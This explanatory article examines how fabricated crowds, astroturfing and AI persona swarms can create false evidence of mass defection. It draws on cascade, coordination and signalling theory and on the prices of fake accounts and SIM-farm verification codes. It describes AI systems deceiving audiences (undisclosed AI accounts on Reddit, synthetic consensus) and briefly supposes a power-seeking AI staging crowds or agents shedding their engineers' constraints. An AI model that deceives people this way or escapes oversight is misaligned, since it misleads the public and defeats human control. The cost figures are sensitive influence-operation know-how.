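# Synthetic crowds and astroturfed mobilization as false evidence of mass defection

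## What counts as false evidence of mass defection

Every government depends on the cooperation of a fairly small group of people, such as military commanders, ministers, judges, police chiefs and major financiers, whom political scientists call elites. Elites defect when they withdraw support from one side in a power struggle and give it to the other. Few want to defect alone, so in a crisis they watch for signals, such as a large crowd, that help them infer how many colleagues would also change sides. False evidence of mass defection is a signal of this kind that somebody has fabricated, staged with real people under a false description, or exaggerated from a real event.

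In the second week of protests, a garrison commander might be ordered to clear the main square by morning. He has seen several thousand posts on his phone from people who describe themselves as students, shopkeepers and soldiers' wives, nearly all saying that the government is finished. He has also seen a forty-second video of a packed square and an announcement from an opposition office abroad that tens of thousands of officials have already switched sides. He can probably refuse the order if the other garrisons are going to refuse it too, but he faces a court martial if he refuses and they obey. All of this material suggests that the government is collapsing, but none of it shows him what the other commanders will do.

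### Four claims that a crowd can support

Someone could use this material to support any of four claims: that many people favour the other side (sympathy), that they are physically in the street (attendance), that officials, soldiers or police have changed sides (defection), or that the regime is losing (collapse). Each can be true while the others are false. People can hate a government and stay at home, and a huge march can take place without any officer changing sides. A regime can survive real defections if they are few or come from units that hardly matter.

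The posts on the commander's phone could show sympathy, and the video could show attendance. The announcement from abroad is about defection, but if it rests on a registration form, it too mostly measures sympathy, because an official can fill in the form in a few minutes, keep his job and go on following orders. The same doubt applies to the claimed register of Iranian defectors.

Rogers and Righetti (2025) point out in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* that people treat the number of protesters as a proxy for a cause's influence, and read likes, shares and follower counts in much the same way. In Turkey, operators pushed slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics with posts that they then deleted. Mainstream media presented several of those slogans as grassroots organising, according to *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019). The trending slogans gave reporters false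 evidence of sympathy.

Online sympathy is also a poor guide to national sympathy where much of the country is offline. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36% of people used the internet in 2025. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who use social media to gauge public opinion may mistake a fabricated consensus among internet users for national opinion. They add that the connected minority overlaps a good deal with journalists, civil servants and politicians. A false impression may therefore reach the people whose defection matters even if it never reaches the countryside.

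A photograph of a real crowd does not prove which side the crowd is on. Ekiert and Perry begin *State-Mobilized Movements* with a "million people march" in Warsaw on 10 April 2016. The marchers carried national flags and Solidarity emblems and walked past heavily equipped police to the Presidential Palace. A distant viewer would have taken the march for an opposition protest, but the marchers made no claims against the government.

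A large rally doesn't necessarily mean that a regime is collapsing. Rally size depends on venue and weather as well as enthusiasm, and the Ash Center's *The Real Numbers*, a comparison of crowds at US presidential rallies, treats the link between rally size and the chance of winning as far from linear. Where soldiers rather than voters decide the outcome, a full square means the regime is losing only if it changes what the soldiers do, and a picture of the crowd doesn't show the soldiers.

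### Astroturfing, bots, personas and synthetic crowds

*Serf and Turf* (2011) uses "astroturfing" for campaigns that an organisation sponsors and disguises as spontaneous, decentralised movements. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the participants, who take central direction while pretending to be ordinary citizens acting independently. Under this second definition, the accounts need not be automated and their posts may be true, but the audience is misled about who is speaking and why.

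Schoch and colleagues also place group behaviour on a spectrum from unrelated users to central control. Genuine grassroots movements fall in between because their members take cues from one another. Finding that some accounts are coordinated is therefore weaker evidence of a fake movement than it seems. Rogers and Righetti found nearly the same pattern of link-sharing in an influence operation and in ordinary media groups passing on news stories, and they could not tell authentic from inauthentic sharing by the pattern alone.

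Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the platforms' term for accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Facebook's Nathaniel Gleicher, who in 2018 applied it to pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy has since narrowed the term to operations in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. The policy's change log shows that Meta also dropped a condition that operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, and removed deception about the popularity of content from the policy's list of forbidden deceptions. Fake crowds mislead people about popularity, although other Meta rules may still cover this. The legal scholar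 evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), regards both coordination and authenticity as "matters of degree" and expects all kinds of actors to exploit the ambiguity.

A bot is an account automated enough to produce content or interact with other accounts by itself. *Exploring social bots* (2024) gives roughly this definition and notes that researchers have not agreed on how much automation is enough, since many accounts are partly automated. A persona is an invented identity with a name, a history and a manner of writing, and either a person or a language model can operate it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI-written accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for argument, where real users debated with the accounts without knowing they were AI-written.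 *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses what the accounts wrote.

A synthetic crowd is a set of fake accounts, personas, registrations or images that someone presents as many real supporters. The Moldovan civic organisation Promo-LEX described one on TikTok. The accounts distributed AI-generated content, some under profile pictures of people in national costume, and used only the same two hashtags although the platform allows five. An ordinary user would have thought that hundreds of thousands of people supported the message. A synthetic crowd can also add apparent witnesses to a real event. On 31 July 2024 the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre held a rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network (2024) recorded that three days later hundreds of accounts on X claimed to have been there, many in oddly similar words.

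### Real people under a false description

The harder cases involve real people. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) sort such cases by asking four questions about an online campaign: whether its content reflects an honest effort to be accurate, whether the actors are what they appear to be, whether someone is orchestrating their behaviour, and whether anyone has disclosed all this to the audience. A single user arguing with himself through a second account, a "sock puppet", is possibly strategic misrepresentation, a botnet probably is, and full astroturfing, which combines careless content, fake actors, central direction and concealment, definitely is. The framework is meant for social networks, but it applies reasonably well to street mobilization.

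Paid demonstrators do attend, but their attendance is not evidence of sympathy to the extent that the money explains it. IBTimes UK's *What Is 'Crowds on Demand'?* reports that the US company Crowds on Demand supplies people to attend protests, rallies and publicity stunts. In Russia, the Kremlin responded to protests by busing supporters into stadiums and paying some of them. Democracy Paradox's *State-Mobilized Movements* (2021), which draws this account from the work of the political scientist Timothy Frye, cautions against dismissing such gatherings as simply fake, and some of those present may well have wanted to come. An officer estimating support needs to know what share would have come unpaid, which a photograph doesn't show.

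It is easy to accuse protesters of being paid. After the "Hands Off" protests in the United States, critics posted clips of buses and matching signs as proof that the protesters were hired. Celina Su, a political scientist, told PolitiFact that handing out signs is normal at protests and does not show that anyone was paid. Almost any large march also has buses, which an official can use as a reason to ignore a real crowd.

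Posts that supporters copy from a script are harder to classify. Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Trend Alert*, joined more than 600 WhatsApp groups that backed India's ruling party, the BJP, before and during the 2019 election. They found 75 campaigns in which an organiser named a hashtag and an hour, and linked to a document of ready-made tweets. One campaign was set for 9 a.m. on 19 March. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 of the prepared tweets. By 9:30 the hashtag was trending across India, and it kept trending until 5 p.m. It drew 46,000 tweets that day, while 416 users posted from the document.

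Those 416 people were real, took part voluntarily and, as far as anyone can tell, were sincere. Columbia Journalism Review cites a researcher's remark that enlisting supporters in coordinated posting is routine campaign practice, and notes that Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour required fake accounts, which these were not. But an observer who took the trend for a spontaneous national mood would have been wrong about how it began, and the number of tweets did not show how many people took part. Officials and journalists added to the error by exaggerating this genuine support. Jakesch and colleagues found that the campaigns were smaller than party claims and media reports had suggested.

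Kunst and colleagues describe a newer variant, which they call cyborg propaganda. Real people still post from their own accounts, but an AI system writes a different text for each of them to match that person's background and usual style. The Indian campaigns were easy to detect because their tweets were identical, and this method removes that trace. It also makes it much harder to tell how far a participant holds the opinion under his name, because tapping "post" on a message somebody else composed is rather weak evidence of sympathy.

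Anonymity alone does not show that a defector is fake. Malkamäki and colleagues accept that people under a repressive government may have to hide who they are, and they count this as misrepresentation only if the anonymous person pretends to be someone else. A real colonel who has decided to change sides has good reason to stay anonymous until the last moment, so a commander reading an unsigned message on his phone has no quick way to tell whether the colonel behind it exists.

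### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

In January 2026 the journal *Science* published a policy article on what software might add to all this. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that work together to manufacture the look of public agreement. Their definition of a malicious AI swarm has five parts. The swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

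- keep persistent identities and memory;
- coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses;
- operate with minimal human oversight;
- can deploy across several platforms.

Older networks repeated rigid scripts on fixed schedules, and detectors caught them because their accounts behaved too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to avoid that similarity. In a crisis that lasts a few days, persistence may be more useful to the operator than adaptation, because an account that has complained about football and bread prices for two years is more convincing than one opened the day before.

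They call what such a swarm would produce synthetic consensus. City St George's, the London university of one of the co-authors, describes it as the illusion that "everyone is saying this". The operator seeds one message in many communities that otherwise have little in common, so that a reader who sees it everywhere infers a majority. The mechanism depends on readers treating the voices as independent, not on anyone believing a particular false fact. A reader might count a thousand opinions when a single operator is writing for all thousand personas.

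Schroeder and colleagues define swarms and warn about them, but they did not measure any. They describe the harms they list as conditional, and say these may materialise where platforms reward coordinated messaging and do little to establish its source. In a follow-up from October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They also narrow the term to exclude floods of AI-written posts and sets of fake accounts that repost central messages on a timetable. They propose four levels of capability. At the first, people use AI to write or translate. At the second, people direct differentiated personas. At the third, a campaign's agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which they treat as speculative, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. The Moldovan accounts, with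 their two hashtags, would rank near the bottom. They judge the nearer danger to be a mixed operation in which people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts, and models supply volume.

That judgement concerns what researchers have documented. The commander could face the problem before the most advanced operations exist, because a few thousand personas under human direction could fill his screen for an evening.

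### Who might stage it

A government has the most obvious use for a loyal crowd, since it wants its officers to think that nobody else is leaving. South Korea's secret service ran covert accounts to influence the 2012 elections, one of the 46 campaigns that Schoch and colleagues compiled. During Uganda's 2021 election, government-related accounts engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook suspended them, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) lists two especially grave types of operation. One is a government's operations against its own citizens, partly because the operator also holds the real power of a state. The other is foreign-led manipulation of another country's debate. A foreign secret service may want a rival's army to hesitate, even if it does not care who governs afterwards.

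An exile movement needs to give the opposite impression from a government. It holds no territory and commands no troops, so its claim to importance rests largely on followers at home whom outsiders cannot count. This gives it a motive to exaggerate their number, but the motive is not evidence that any given movement has done so. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect the most immediate risk in conflict-affected African states to come from domestic governments and their challengers, with outside powers running their own campaigns or helping local partners.

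Any of these can hire contractors to do the work, at prices that Schroeder and colleagues call remarkably low. *Serf and Turf* described a trade in which a customer pays an agent, who recruits and pays the people who post. Kunst and colleagues name two current suppliers, LogiVote and the Chinese firm GoLaxy. LogiVote writes individual comments for supporters to publish and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. GoLaxy's leaked documents describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content at scale. A contractor may have no stake in which side wins, and hiring one adds an intermediary between the crowd and whoever ordered it.

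In AI-risk scenarios, the operator could also be an AI system that seeks power for itself, or the people who back it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest something similar, that a society of agents might abandon its engineers' constraints after the norms the agents formed among themselves shift.

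## Theories of how a visible crowd changes allegiance

Most theories of sudden political change start from the fact that changing sides becomes safer as more people do it, because a government can court-martial ten officers but can hardly court-martial half its army.

### Thresholds and cascades

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the simplest account in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others they must see join before they join too. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. This is a cascade, in which people act partly because others already have. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

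The same arithmetic applies to ten garrison commanders with thresholds from 0 to 9. One mutinies whatever the others do, and the other nine follow in turn. If the second commander needs to see two colleagues defect rather than one, the mutiny stops at one man, although the mood of the army is almost the same. Now suppose somebody circulates a convincing false report of a defection. The commanders count two defectors, one real and one invented, and the two men with a threshold of 2 change sides. The three real defectors are then enough to move the commander with a threshold of 3, and the rest follow.

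In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process follows the rule

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and settles where F(r) = r. A fake that makes the share look larger by an amount p changes the rule to F[r(t) + p]. Exposing the fake restores the original rule, but r may have grown in the meantime. If F(r) is now larger than r, the real defectors are numerous enough to keep the run going without the fake. Otherwise nobody else joins. In the example, exposure saves the government if it comes before the two hesitant commanders have moved, and achieves nothing afterwards.

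The effect of a small fake crowd depends on the exact spread of thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. One invented defector could tip the outcome close to that point, but even a thousand might not be enough far from it. The operator of a fake crowd cannot see people's thresholds, so he is probably guessing at the effect it will have.

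Real crowds are also poor evidence of opinion in this model. Granovetter drew random crowds of 100 from a city with evenly spread thresholds, and in just over half of such draws, at most one person riots. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", which applies to the absence of a crowd as much as to a large one.

In one variant of the threshold model, friends count double. A man with a threshold of 50% would not join if 48 out of 100 people were rioting and all of them were strangers. If 20 of the 100 are his friends and 15 of those friends are among the 48 rioters, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. An officer presumably gives more weight to his academy classmates than to shopkeepers, so a few messages that seem to come from men he trained with may move him more than a thousand anonymous personas.

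Granovetter assumes that people see correctly how many others have joined, which a fake crowd prevents. He also assumes that larger numbers make each person more willing to join. Protesters might instead stay at home once enough others are going, a possibility that *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* tested in an experiment in Hong Kong. The second assumption is more likely to hold for mutineers, because their punishment depends heavily on whether the mutiny succeeds.

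### Hidden discontent and unexpected turnout

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran explained why revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak, a behavior he calls preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support after minor events make the opposition seem slightly larger. In 1991 he applied the theory to the fall of communist rule in Eastern Europe, which had surprised both the rulers and their opponents.

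A fake crowd could in principle set off such a collapse, because only the opposition's apparent size has to grow. But it could only bring out discontent that already exists. Loyal officers who see a larger opposition have no reason to leave except fear of ending up on the losing side. Nobody can measure the discontent beforehand, because the people who feel it are hiding it.

Susanne Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, treated turnout as information. She studied 42 mass demonstrations held on Mondays in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In her interpretation, the marches undermined the East German regime by making public some of what people had privately known about how malign it was. Once this information was out, the marches revealed less and slowly died away.

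In Lohmann's theory, opinion responds to the difference between actual and expected turnout rather than to sheer numbers. Watchers discount extremists, who would have marched anyway, and learn most from moderates. The operator of a synthetic crowd who followed this theory would send a commander posts that appear to come from students, shopkeepers and soldiers' wives rather than party activists. The tactic would weaken with use, because once officers expect ten thousand hostile posts in any crisis, that many will no longer surprise them. The Leipzig marches were different because the city's residents could see them for themselves every week.

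### Officers who back the expected winner

In *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, Casper and Tyson (2014) link protests to the elites who can remove a ruler. Citizens deciding whether to protest and elites deciding whether to join a coup face similar problems, since nobody in either group wants to act against the leadership alone. A protest pools what many citizens know and gives elites a public signal, to which they "overreact". A general learns something about the regime from the crowd, but he also knows that the other generals have seen it, so he gives it more weight than it deserves as evidence alone.

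Casper and Tyson also found that protests have a stronger effect on coups in countries with free media. This fits the theory, because free reporting makes a protest more believable and more widely known. However, their data cover actual protests and can't show whether a fabricated one would work as well. In *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, a study of 1951 to 2005, Johnson and Thyne likewise argue that protests help plotters coordinate. They expected the effect to be strongest when the protests are nonviolent or close to the capital.

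A visible crowd may instead turn some officers against the protesters. Soldiers fighting an insurgency often see peaceful protest as the enemy's work, and they may seize power to stop it rather than to help it. A movement that inflates its crowds could therefore provoke the army into acting against it.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, he regards coups as coordination games rather than as battles, which the stronger force wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins. Each officer wants to do what the others do, so he acts on what he expects them to do. An officer who dislikes the plotters will still join if he expects them to win.

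This gives plotters a reason to lie about the army itself. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh argues that successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup, which he calls "making a fact". The officers then follow to avoid a civil war or being on the losing side. A CIA-backed radio campaign tried something similar in Guatemala in 1954. Singh also found that high-ranking plotters succeed more often, but no one can check the rank of an anonymous persona.

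A bluff that fails may leave the regime safer. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, its relative strength is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Officers may then keep obeying, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects no one else to rebel. The model has other equilibria, so this outcome is not certain.

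### How far one sign should change a belief

Suppose the commander puts the chance that a mass defection is under way at 10%. He then sees a sign of one, such as a video of soldiers embracing protesters. If a defection is real, the sign appears with probability 0.8, and if there is none it appears with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives

(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%

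If faking is so easy that the sign appears with probability 0.6 even when nobody has defected, the numerator stays at 0.08 but the denominator rises to 0.62. The commander should then put the probability of defection at only about 13%.

| | Hard to fake | Easy to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign if defection is real | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of the sign if it is not | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 1.33 |
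| Belief after seeing the sign | 64% | 13% |
| Belief after not seeing it | 2% | 5% |

The likelihood ratio is the first row divided by the second, and a ratio of 1 would make the sign uninformative. A commander who doesn't know how easy faking has become will still assume a false-sign rate of 0.05 and arrive at an estimate of 64%. The operator benefits as long as officers underestimate this rate. Once they correct it, the operator loses that advantage, but genuine defectors also become harder to believe, because their video raises a well-informed commander's estimate only to 13%.

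More signs of defection strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. About ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, provide as much evidence as one sign with a ratio of 16. If a single operator made all ten, the last nine add almost nothing to the first.

A sign has a high likelihood ratio when it is harder to produce if the claim is false, which is different from being expensive. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) makes this argument about small violent groups that try to start revolutions. The public can learn about antigovernment feeling from their attacks because the groups depend on the population for material support, even if the attackers know nothing that other people don't. Fake accounts need no such support, and a rich sponsor can hire a crowd whether or not anyone sympathises. A named colonel who brings his battalion to the square in daylight risks his life,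 and it is hard to see how an operator could arrange that without a real colonel.

Costly signals can also work against the side that sends them. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) gives the example of a government that puts large numbers of police on the streets. Citizens may infer that the leader fears collapse, and become more aggressive.

### Officers who see through the fake

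The calculation above suggests that well-informed officers are fairly safe from fakes. The main objection is that a commander has to predict what his colleagues will do, and whether the video is real may hardly matter for that. If he thinks it is fake but expects the other garrisons to believe it and change sides, he has good reason to change sides too. If enough officers reason this way, they will defect even though none of them believed the video.

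Little (2017), in *Propaganda and credulity*, worked out a version of this for government propaganda. Citizens see a public signal of the government's performance that propaganda has inflated. They want their level of support to match the true performance, with weight 1 − λ, and to match what other people do, with weight λ. A share ε of them are credulous and take the signal at face value. The rest know exactly how inflated it is, but they respond to a fraction

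λε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))

of the inflation as if it were true. If a quarter of the people are credulous and the weight on matching others is 0.75, that fraction is 43%. If the weight rises to 0.95, it is 83%. As the weight approaches 1, informed people behave just like credulous ones, or in Little's words "the blind lead the sighted". The credulous can't copy the informed, because they don't know that there is anything to correct.

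The result probably also applies to officers in a coup, because they care a great deal about matching each other, although Little's citizens choose a degree of support while a mutineer either defects or doesn't. The effect disappears if ε is zero and this is common knowledge. Ten commanders could each learn privately that the video is fake and still suppose that the other nine believe it. Exposing the fake stops the run only if each commander knows the others have heard about it.

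When a country had one national radio station, an officer who heard a broadcast could assume that his colleagues had heard it too. Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* notes in the preface to its revised edition that plotters now gain little by seizing the station, since even very small countries may have a dozen, and social media matter more than broadcasting. An officer who sees a post in his own feed doesn't know which colleagues have seen it. This makes a fake less useful for coordinating a mutiny, but it also weakens a correction, because he doesn't know who has seen that either.

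Who exposes the fake also matters. A government would deny a mass defection whether or not one was happening, so its denial is almost no evidence either way. It would do better to show the supposed defectors at their posts, live, on a channel that all the garrisons are watching. Even this has to happen early, because once enough officers have defected, the others are following real defectors.

Private conversation can increase or reduce the number of people a rumour mobilises. In *The Power of Whispers* (Chen, Lu and Suen, 2016), everyone hears the same rumour about the regime's strength, and the rumour may be informative or pure noise. People compare it with what they privately know, and each tells one other person whether they believe it. If the rumour is close to the truth, many people hear it confirmed and respond strongly. It can even mobilise more people than the same news would if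 everyone trusted it completely. If it is far from the truth, most people tell each other that they don't believe it, and fewer join.

A claim that two battalions have defected might work better than a claim of tens of thousands of defections. But the main version of Chen and colleagues' model assumes that people honestly report what they think. A persona that poses as a fellow officer and confirms every rumour would break that assumption, and it could sustain belief in a claim that honest conversation would have discredited.

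### A regime that biases what citizens see

Little's informed citizens know how large the lie is. The economist Chris Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, considers people who know that the regime lies but not by how much. The regime has a strength θ, which it knows and the citizens don't, and it falls if the share of citizens who rise up is larger than θ. Below 0 it falls in any case, and at 1 or above it survives even if everybody rises. Each citizen i sees only

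xᵢ = θ + a + εᵢ

where εᵢ is random noise and a is a bias that the regime secretly adds, at a cost. The citizens are rational and know that regimes do this. They rise up if they put the chance of success at p or higher, where p reflects the danger of taking part. Edmond assumes that the temptation to let others take the risk is not overwhelming.

The model has exactly one equilibrium. Citizens rise up if their signal is below a certain level, and the regime falls if its strength is below a certain threshold. Without bias, that threshold is 1 − p, so if p is 0.25, every regime with strength below 0.75 falls. The main result is that, for a fixed number of signals, secret bias makes the regime harder to overthrow if each signal is precise enough. Edmond's 2011 working paper shows that as the signals become arbitrarily precise, the threshold drops to 0 and every regime that could survive does.

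Precise information helps a regime that lies about its strength, because citizens' signals are then close together and a small bias moves almost all of them across the line between rising and staying at home. Citizens can't subtract the bias, because its size depends on the regime's strength, which they are trying to estimate. If they could pool their signals and act as one, they could infer the regime's true strength, and the bias would be useless. When signals are imprecise and each further bit of bias is harder to produce than the last, more regimes fall than if none of them could lie.

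Adding sources has a different effect from making each source more precise. In the 2013 version of Edmond's model, a regime becomes easier to overthrow if its costs of manipulation grow with the number of signals, unless controlling information has strong economies of scale. Language models could plausibly provide such economies, since a system that runs personas in one forum can run them in a hundred at little extra cost. Edmond's model predates language models, so this application is an inference.

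Unlike the citizens in Edmond's model, commanders are few and know one another. If they can telephone each other freely, they come close to pooling their signals. Cutting the lines between garrisons may therefore protect a government's propaganda as well as prevent plotting.

### When the challenger can do it too

An extension in the 2011 working paper adds an opposition that secretly lowers the signals by e, so citizens see θ + a − e plus noise. In every case where the regime survives, the two efforts satisfy a = κe, where κ measures how much more costly manipulation is for the opposition. If their costs are equal, the biases cancel out. Edmond's numerical examples set κ at 1.5, 2 and 5, which gives the regime the advantage. The opposition's efforts then bring down some regimes that would otherwise have survived, but with precise signals the regime still does better than if neither side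 could manipulate the signals. Cheap synthetic crowds would probably lower κ, perhaps below 1, where the opposition would add more bias than the regime.

But the extension assumes that the opposition knows the regime's strength as well as the regime does, whereas an exile movement usually has to guess. A challenger who can't adjust his lie to the regime's actual strength tends to exaggerate by the same amount every time, and rational observers learn to subtract it. Edmond notes that the dissidents in Bueno de Mesquita's model are in this position, since they don't know the regime's type and choose a single level of effort, which the public can work out.

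Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, let both the regime and the opposition bias the signals citizens see, and assume that citizens take those signals at face value. They add committed partisans who always attack and whose number neither side knows in advance. Neither side spends anything on biasing signals when the regime is certain to fall or certain to survive. When the outcome is uncertain, the opposition spends more the more it stands to gain relative to its costs. According to the abstract, a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda, but in the paper's worked solution both sides spend the same positive amount. The abstract's claim is therefore a weak basis for predicting that a failing government will stop its propaganda.

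Lukyanov and Makhmudova accept that naive citizens may make propaganda look more effective than it is, and their example from Belarus suggests the same. In 2020 the authorities announced that Lukashenko had won over 80% of the vote, a figure so implausible that it helped bring people into the streets.

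## Market prices of fake supporters and hired crowds

Registering a fake supporter online costs between a few cents and a few dollars. Recorded prices for hiring a demonstrator range from roughly $20 to $90 a day.

### The price of a phone check

Most online platforms open a new account only after the user enters a code sent by text message (SMS) to their phone number. This SMS verification is meant to confirm that a person with a phone is behind the account. Sellers bypass it with SIM farms, racks of equipment holding thousands of SIM cards, and charge customers for each code.

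Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these codes for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and picked five of the top ten, mainly because their prices and stock were openly available. The index uses only four at a time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It weights average prices by stock, so scarce phone numbers barely affect them. The index misses private deals and governments that run their own SIM cards. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, suspects that governments still outsource some of this work to small sellers.

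A SIM card can generally verify only one account on a given service, according to an article reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025), so 10,000 new WhatsApp accounts require about 10,000 numbers. The seller can use the same cards for hundreds of other platforms, but has to recover most of their cost from the few apps in high demand. Requiring a verification code therefore sets a minimum price for a new account, which is higher where SIM cards are expensive or buyers must show photo ID. In the year to July 2025, the average code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

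Prices differ almost as much between platforms. The worldwide average for verifying an account was $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok, $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp. At these prices, verifying 10,000 accounts costs about $1,000 on X and $10,200 on WhatsApp. The gap is wider for American phone numbers, which The Jerusalem Post prices at $0.08 for X and about $3 for WhatsApp, or $800 and $30,000 for 10,000 accounts. An operator might still prefer WhatsApp, because a message in a garrison's group chat probably worries an officer more than a stranger's public post.

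The supply of fake accounts is unlikely to run short. In October 2025, police in Latvia and partner countries broke up a network that rented out phone numbers from over 80 countries, mostly to fraudsters. They seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 SIM cards. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) puts the network's fake accounts at close to 50 million. That is about 1,250 for every seized card, so the network had probably used up many more cards before the raid.

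### Price rises before elections

The Cambridge team also looked at prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while those on Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections. The team suspects that influence operations caused the increases. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, so an operator who wants to pass for a local has to buy local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election and few readers will notice where it was registered.

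The contrast between platforms fits this explanation, but the evidence is fairly weak. Prices also rise when supply falls, which could happen if WhatsApp tightened its checks before an election or a government restricted SIM sales. The buyers could also be parties sending bulk messages or fraudsters exploiting the campaign. Stock data would not distinguish high demand from tight supply, because both reduce stock. A better test would trace the phone numbers sold in those weeks to the accounts they opened and examine what those accounts posted.

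Payment records offer a little support. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga tests the market for fake engagement every year. Its latest report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), traced about $265,000 in payments to one Russia-based seller over 26 months. The seller's business was very active in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. But this is only one seller, and most of what fake accounts promote is commercial, including cryptocurrency scams.

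Whatever the cause, the increase would hardly deter anyone. A 15% rise adds about $1,500 to the cost of 10,000 WhatsApp accounts.

### From registered accounts to a working crowd

The $1,000 figure for 10,000 accounts on X leaves out several costs. Some verifications fail, and platforms remove some of the accounts that pass. The rest need text to post, regular upkeep and some way to hide that one operator runs them all.

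When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time using phone numbers from one large seller and over 90% of the time using numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business phone service, and many platforms block them. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from ordinary customers' numbers.

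StratCom's test gives the best figures on removal. Between September and November 2025, the researchers bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own non-political posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts supplied this engagement. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed 50.4% of these accounts on average, compared with about 13% in the 2024 test. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96%, X 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%.

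Both kinds of loss can go into a rough formula. If an operator wants N accounts still working after five weeks, the verification bill is

N × p / (a × s)

where p is the price of a code, a is the share of attempts that succeed and s is the share of accounts that survive. For 10,000 accounts on X, with p = $0.10, a = 0.9 and s = 0.18, the bill is about $6,200. On TikTok, with p = $0.11 and s = 0.96, it is about $1,300. The formula assumes that sellers charge for failed attempts, and the success rate comes from Facebook. StratCom's accounts were also bulk amplifiers, and more careful personas might last longer. In a crisis that ends within a week, many of these removals would come too late to matter.

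Fake engagement can still make a crowd look larger after the accounts behind it are removed. Four weeks after the purchase, 70% of the fake engagement on VKontakte was still visible, although nearly all the accounts that produced it were gone within five weeks. The share was 43% on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook, 84% on Instagram and 100% on Bluesky.

Slow delivery may be a bigger problem for someone trying to influence a commander by morning. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the order within 72 hours, down from about 96% a year earlier. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of better detection.

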